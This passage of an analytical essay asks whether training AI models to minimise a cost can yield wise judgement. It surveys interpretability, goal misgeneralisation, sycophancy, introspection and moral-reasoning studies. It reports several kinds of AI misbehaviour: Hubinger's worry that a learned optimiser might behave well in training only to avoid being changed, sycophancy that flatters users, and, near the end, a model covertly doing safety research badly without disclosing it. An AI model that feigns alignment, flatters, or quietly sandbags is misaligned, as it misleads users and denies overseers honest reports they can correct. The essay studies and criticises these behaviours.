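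Training a network only to predict moves had thus given it a model of the board. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a later investigation that found many local rules for turning over discs instead of the one general rule a person would learn. One of these local rules applied only when a player had just moved to the square A4 and the two squares beside it were occupied.

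Training produced something neater in a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied, which added numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, five hours after 10 is 3. The network treated each number as a rotation and combined two rotations using the identities for sines and cosines that pupils learn at school. It then in effect scored each possible answer c to the sum of a and b by:

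cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

This is largest when c is correct, and the network added the scores for several values of k to separate the right answer from near misses. At first it memorised its training sums instead and failed on the others, which it got right only much later. Its error on the training sums was already close to zero before then, so that error alone couldn't show which method it was using. Training also pushed the weights towards zero, which favoured the rotations over a memorised table.

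Kumar and colleagues compare two neural networks that draw the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. A small network drew each picture by computing each point's colour from its position, and one line of descent led to the skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to draw it.

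The two pictures look identical, but the networks are organised very differently. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers and both sides of the face depend on it. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network draws the two sides using separate, entangled patterns, and changing one weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured and entangled representation". They suggest that the order of discovery matters, because Picbreeder's visitors found symmetry long before they found a skull.

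The comparison is striking but limited, because being able to draw other skulls doesn't help a network that only has to draw one. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training on many skulls would produce a tidier network. They also mention that an evolutionary search produced bloated networks too when given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, so the cause may be the fixed target more than gradient descent.

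They find hints of the same disorder in language models. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but it may have had either one method for counting anything or just more separate methods. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but couldn't do the same with an ape's hand.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer as roughly 92, another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. People also misdescribe their own thinking, but rewarding good explanations may still fail to train metacognition, because a model can learn to explain itself well without monitoring what it does.

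Given these findings, any sapience that training produces might be piecemeal. A model could learn to doubt itself about drug doses and about legal deadlines as two unrelated habits, and then bluff about plumbing. People can be uneven in this way too, since a careful doctor may be reckless with her savings. But the model's humility would be least reliable in unfamiliar cases, where people need it most, and tests of wise behaviour that use only familiar cases could miss this.

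### Running past the coin

The same uncertainty applies to what a trained agent pursues, as in Hubinger and colleagues' example of the red doors. They use the term "mesa-optimiser" for a learned system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and warn that it might perform well in training because it understood that its developers would otherwise change it.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed part of this in 2022 with CoinRun, a computer game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past the coin to the end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made this less common. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. After training in levels where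 keys were scarce, it kept collecting keys when there were more than it could use.

Neither game shows that the agent searched for ways to reach a goal. It might only have had a habit of moving right. But the agent had learned something other than what its designers rewarded, and they could not have detected this from its training score.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, from the same year, explains why such results shouldn't surprise us. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and those mostly concern rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button exists and have no interest in pressing it, much as a person can refuse a drug they know would be intensely rewarding. Turner doesn't show that an agent could never come to pursue reward, because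 training will also strengthen flattery if flattering the person with the button has often led to a reward.

A learned goal can be better or worse than the score that produced it. A model whose raters reward accuracy might learn the goal of being accurate or the goal of pleasing the raters, and it would behave the same way with either goal wherever the raters could check the facts.

### What the cost leaves unexplained

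The cost function explains some of what training builds. Bachmann and Nagarajan used the next-token objective, and the way training applies it, to work out which step on the path a model would get wrong and why. Similarly, a model of the board would clearly help a network predict legal moves in Othello.

But according to the explanation claim, knowing the cost is enough, and these experiments count heavily against that. The two skulls, for example, match the same target but have different workings. A defender can add the training data, the network's design, the starting weights and the order of the examples to the explanation. With a complete record of these, somebody could repeat the training and get the same system. They would still have to examine it to find out how it worked, just as we would still have to ask why Willa advised a compromise even if we had a complete record of her upbringing.

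Researchers who examined these systems explained their behaviour by what the systems had learned to represent or pursue. Huang and colleagues' network finds the first step because it starts from the goal. The CoinRun agent passes the coin because it has learned to head for the end of the level. Someone who knew only its reward would have expected it to stop at the coin.

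## What trained systems show of wise judgement

Minimising a cost can produce high intelligence. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The evaluation group METR (2026) found that the best public models succeed half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person about 27 hours, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A new proof is also good evidence of understanding, the first of the six capacities on the working list, at least in the sense of coping with an unfamiliar case. Evidence about the other five is more mixed.

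A model may fail a test of wisdom because its developers minimised the wrong cost, or because it is too small or too old. A failure would count against the origin claim only if no cost would have produced the missing capacity. Some objections don't depend on test results. Searle would still deny that a model that passed every test understands anything, because he thinks no program is enough for understanding. Sparrow and Flenady would still ask who vouches for its advice. Nor could a test establish the identity claim, since a wise model would show that training can produce wisdom, not that wisdom consists in lowering a cost.

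### Training a model to predict its own mistakes

Developers seldom train a model on a cost that measures self-knowledge directly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten fairly small open models on such a cost in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. Before answering a multiple-choice question, each model had to predict its accuracy, measured as the probability it gave to the right option. The cost grew with the squared gap between predicted and actual accuracy. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers kept some topics out of training to use in the tests.

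Before training, the models' estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on the held-out topics. Some of the improvement may come from a change in method, because the researchers took the untrained models' estimates from their written output and the trained models' estimates from their internal activity.

The models hadn't learned quite what the cost rewarded. In many cases their predictions followed their *output consistency*, which measures how far a model concentrates its probability on a few options:

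consistency = 1 − H / ln(number of options)

H is the entropy of the model's answers, which is highest when it finds every option equally likely. For a question with four options, consistency and accuracy can come apart like this:

| Probabilities the model gives | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 to the right answer, 0.01 to each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.97 to one wrong answer, 0.01 to each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
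| 0.5 to the right answer, 0.5 to one wrong answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 to each | 0.25 | 0 |

A model that relies on consistency can detect when it is guessing, but it can't distinguish a consistent wrong answer from a consistent right one. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, one model's predictions followed its true accuracy almost perfectly (0.99). In medicine, the same kind of model's predictions followed its consistency (0.94) more closely than its accuracy (0.81), and it was confident about many questions that it reliably got wrong. Models trained on arithmetic also relied on consistency when tested on science or medicine. They learned to use consistency early in training and could apply it in any subject, but they learned to predict their true accuracy later and only for questions similar to those in training.

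Yax and colleagues compare knowledge of accuracy to what an outside observer might learn about a friend, such as that the friend is good at sums and bad at geography. Reading one's own consistency is more like looking inward. They doubt that any thinker could do much better by looking inward alone, since a false belief can feel as firm as a true one. They cite a 2021 experiment in which people's confidence in what they saw also reflected their consistency more than their accuracy, so this limit doesn't seem to come from gradient descent. Daphne can't find all her errors by introspection either, which is one reason she asks a colleague.

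The experiment is good evidence that minimising a cost function can produce a modest kind of humility that carries over to new subjects. But it counts against the explanation claim, because anyone who knew only that the cost function rewarded models for predicting their accuracy would have wrongly expected them to track it everywhere. The study can't show whether a model would act on its self-knowledge, because after training, these versions could predict their accuracy but could no longer answer the questions.

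Other research suggests that models find it harder to act on knowledge of their own abilities than to acquire it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports findings that vary considerably between abilities. Models can predict better than chance whether they will succeed at a task, but their predictions don't improve as they become familiar with the task and rarely lead them to change their approach. In one study, models struggled to adjust their confidence after doing badly, although people managed to. Long chains of reasoning helped models with puzzles about digits but made them worse at judging which of their answers were right.

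Psychologists measure how well people judge their own answers by dividing what their confidence reveals about their errors by what their performance on the task would predict. A ratio of 1 means the confidence uses all the information behind the answers. Liu and colleagues cite ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 for models that stated their confidence in words, and about 0.85 to 1.05 in another study that calculated confidence from the probabilities of the models' tokens. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, but some of the information a network holds about its own reliability may be missing from the confidence it states. The rating scale also matters. When researchers asked for confidence from 0 to 100, more than three-quarters of the replies used just three numbers, and a scale from 0 to 20 gave better results.

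Some of these weaknesses look temporary. GPT-5 could describe how it had weighed the factors in a decision about as well as people can, whereas the older GPT-4o could not. Liu and colleagues report that adding a reward for metacognitive accuracy made models' expressions of doubt match their internal uncertainty better. This suggests that the mismatch comes from the cost function developers usually choose.

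### Noticing an injected thought

A model could learn which topics it is bad at without monitoring its own thinking. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to test for monitoring more directly. He identified the pattern of activity that a concept such as poetry produces inside a Claude model, added that pattern to the network during a conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Nothing in the text revealed the answer, so a correct report had to depend on the model's internal state. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time and almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

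In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a model described something "like a gentle intrusion" after an injection of "poetry", and guessed that it concerned language, or perhaps poetry. The guess is evidence that the model had some access to its own state, but the graceful description isn't, because the model learned to write from people who describe their inner lives.

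Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen and Llama, with 821 concepts. Qwen did better, detecting up to 54% of the injected concepts, depending on the layer that received the injection, but it never named more than 14% correctly. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Neither model reported an injection when there was none, although only 80 trials tested this.

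Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something odd and then guess what it is. They compare this to an influential account of human introspection, in which people detect that something has happened in their minds and make up the details. Injections also made Qwen more likely to agree with strange suggestions. At one setting, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain those reports.

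Lindsey's models may have detected only that their state was unusual, not that someone had altered it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that both were true on exactly the same trials in Lindsey's design. They added trials in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering the network. Four open models often mistook these for injections, though Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. They argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own states as such. A simple rule that printed a warning whenever the network's activity was unusually strong could also detect injections, without representing the network's states in this way.

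Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. A simple classifier given only the input did as well as the models, so the models might have worked out the labels from the text, as an outsider could.

In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), researchers injected concepts into models that process pictures, and the models often reported seeing those concepts in the image. The researchers then replaced the image's traces inside the network with those of a plain grey picture. When they made the replacement by the fifteenth layer, the models correctly reported an injected thought, but when they made it later, the models often still said the concept was visible.

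Training can greatly improve these results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a little extra training enabled a model to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms, although it had not trained on those concepts. Singh and colleagues warn that such training may add a special mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general ability. Their warning bears on whether introspection arises by itself, but the origin claim requires only that training can produce it. A bigger worry is that detecting an injected concept is very different from noticing, as Daphne does, that one needs a colleague's help.

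### Humility when somebody wants an answer

Daphne also has to say so while the patient is waiting. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a test of something similar. Suppose a chain's busiest shops have the most staff. Hiring might raise sales, or busy shops might need more people. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.5 a statistical relationship and asked for either academic scrutiny or practical recommendations. Each model had 60 trials of each kind.

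All four models were much less careful about cause and effect when asked for practical advice, and there they didn't differ significantly from one another. They should have been more careful there, because a manager about to hire 50 people needs a warning about cause and effect more than a reviewer does. The models could give that warning, since they did so when the researchers asked for scrutiny. The failure therefore seems to come from training that rewards helpful-sounding answers, rather than from a limit on what training can produce.

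Chang explains sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, in the same way. If raters reward agreement and reassurance more often than correction, a model learns to agree. The usual mathematics of training on preferences shows how a small bias can grow. Suppose raters choose an agreeable answer over an accurate one 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the agreeable answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The language model's training then balances reward against the penalty β for changing its behaviour, and the best balance is:

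new odds = old odds × e^(gap in reward / β)

If the model started out giving each answer half the time, it will end up giving the agreeable answer 69% of the time when β is 0.5, and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. Training has turned a slight preference among raters into a near-certainty in the model. If 60% of the raters had preferred the accurate answer, the same training with β at 0.1 would have made the model accurate 98% of the time, so sycophancy is a fault of the particular cost function.

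Sycophancy is still a serious fault in an adviser. Someone who wants approval for an angry letter to her sister may get it from a chatbot, but Chang notes that a wise adviser would ask whether anyone else would be affected. Sycophancy may also harm the user's own judgement. On Wisdom's *Episode 67* lists a 2025 preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues titled "Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence".

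A model isn't responding to reasons if it gives way to whoever is asking, or if it ignores an opponent. Liu and colleagues cite a study of debates between models in which the debaters grew more certain as they argued, and sometimes both were highly confident of winning. If each debater puts its chances of winning at 75%, at least one has failed to take in what the other said.

### Seeing what matters in other people's lives

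Language models did well on simple tests of social judgement some time ago. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) compared five chatbots with 276 people on the same test. Three of the chatbots were significantly better than the people at suggesting suitable behaviour. Neuroscience News reports that six models beat the average person on tests of emotional intelligence. This is fair evidence of perspective-taking, but a written test tends to present the important facts and little else, whereas Willa has to work out which of her children's complaints matters.

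In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find the important facts for themselves. Six models and some lay people responded to 12 moral stories from earlier research. They had to identify what mattered morally, weigh it, give reasons, reach a judgement and say what else they would want to know. About 590 other people then compared pairs of answers without being told to look for a particular verdict. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and several did better.

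The second experiment used 12 new stories that buried the important facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. This time, three models did significantly worse than lay people at identifying what mattered. The estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply that raters would have preferred its answer to the lay answer about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. The other three models did about as well as the lay people, as did a group of professional philosophers.

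The human answers had an advantage because the researchers picked the best of several for each story. The models are also old. Some of them coped with the new stories, so the result suggests a temporary weakness more than a limit of the method. It is also a reason to be cautious about the tests, since the weakness had not shown up on the familiar stories.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that newer models have more moral knowledge than their answers show. (Lazar also worked on the study by Kilov and colleagues.) Zhu and Lazar used MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should contain. Models that write a free analysis usually get only 60 to 75% of the marks. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write a checklist instead and measured how much of the philosophers' checklist it covered.

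| Model | Coverage by its own checklist (%) | Score for its free analysis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |

Points that only the models raised also outnumbered points that only the philosophers raised by more than two to one. 44% of the philosophers' items were too specific by MoReBench's own rules. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality much better than researchers had thought.

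The bottom rows of the table complicate that conclusion. Llama 3.2 3B is tiny by current standards, yet its checklists were nearly as good as those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while its free analyses were much worse. So it seems easy to know which considerations might matter and hard to choose among them. Zhu and Lazar distinguish the two tasks and say better training is needed to close the gap. McDowell likewise thought kindness lies in seeing which fact to act on.

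Models can also respond to irrelevant details. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. We would doubt a judge's judgement if her sentences depended on whether she had enjoyed her lunch, however well she explained them.

*CLASH* (2025) tested how well models judge high-stakes dilemmas from the standpoint of people with different values. Human participants were right 92.8% of the time, but the models had trouble recognising when someone would be torn. Qwen3-32B, for example, wrote in its reasoning that an option "might be acceptable" and then gave a definite answer. Models also struggled when a person's values had changed, which matters when advising a couple on whether to have a child. Developers could try to train models to recognise hard choices, since raters can reward a model for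 calling a choice hard.

A high score on a questionnaire is much weaker evidence than any of this, because a dishonest person who had read Aristotle could also score well. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) reports 44 runs of a questionnaire across nine families of models. The models averaged 90.4 out of 100 for practical wisdom, their highest score, and 76.9 for temperance, their lowest. Johnson and colleagues recommend that tests of machine wisdom give as much context as a real situation, change the surface details of any published problem, and mark the reasoning as well as the result.

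### Judgement at work

Professional work comes closer to that standard, because the worker has to decide what is important before anyone marks the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 answered up to 88.4% of the knowledge questions correctly when it could look things up. In the judgments that candidates must also write, the models' legal reasoning scored below 40% on average, although 72% of their factual statements were correct. These models are well behind the current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what is possible now. The gap between knowing the law and applying it resembles the gap between the moral checklists and the analyses.

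That gap persists in newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and marked the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

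Most of the faults Epoch found are failures of metacognition. In research tasks the models settled for their first attempts, recycled existing ideas and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A researcher with the same technical skill and more humility would have asked whether the first result made sense. Epoch's standard is high, and 82% isn't far below it, so better models may remove part of the shortfall. But two models with similar benchmark scores differed by 17 points, which suggests that judgement doesn't simply rise with whatever the benchmarks measure.

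Choosing which research is worth doing is a purer test of wise judgement. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would match at least that many labels, about 55 of the 92, about 4% of the time. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November and reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) that two scored near chance and one scored below it.

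These results support critics of the method more than any others in this area. If the models were merely immature, the newer ones should have done better, but they didn't, even though they are much stronger at mathematics. The particular cost function used in training remains a plausible explanation. A program can check a proof in minutes, whereas a research proposal may take years to succeed or fail, so models get far less feedback on their research taste. The labels may also partly reflect fashion among experts, who don't always agree. Developers could test the cost-function explanation by training a model on old proposals whose results are now known, then asking it to choose between new ones in another field. If such training kept failing, the origin claim would be harder to believe for this part of wisdom.

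### Doubts that a model keeps to itself

Judging goals is the last capacity on the working list and the hardest to test. Haugeland was confident that no computer could distinguish what it ought to do from what someone had told it to do. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that a model did some safety research badly without saying so, that this was associated with ethical doubts about the work, and that in many cases the model could arguably have refused openly.

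If the model's doubts caused its poor work, it was not simply pursuing the goal it had been given, but doing poor work is a bad way to object. When Willa thinks a compromise would be unfair to one of her children, she says so, and the other child can reply that she has misunderstood. Nobody can answer a hidden objection, so nobody finds out whether it was a good one. Training might teach a model to voice its doubts if the cost rewarded open refusal, or to hide them if the cost penalised every refusal, but neither cost would settle whether the doubts were about the right things.
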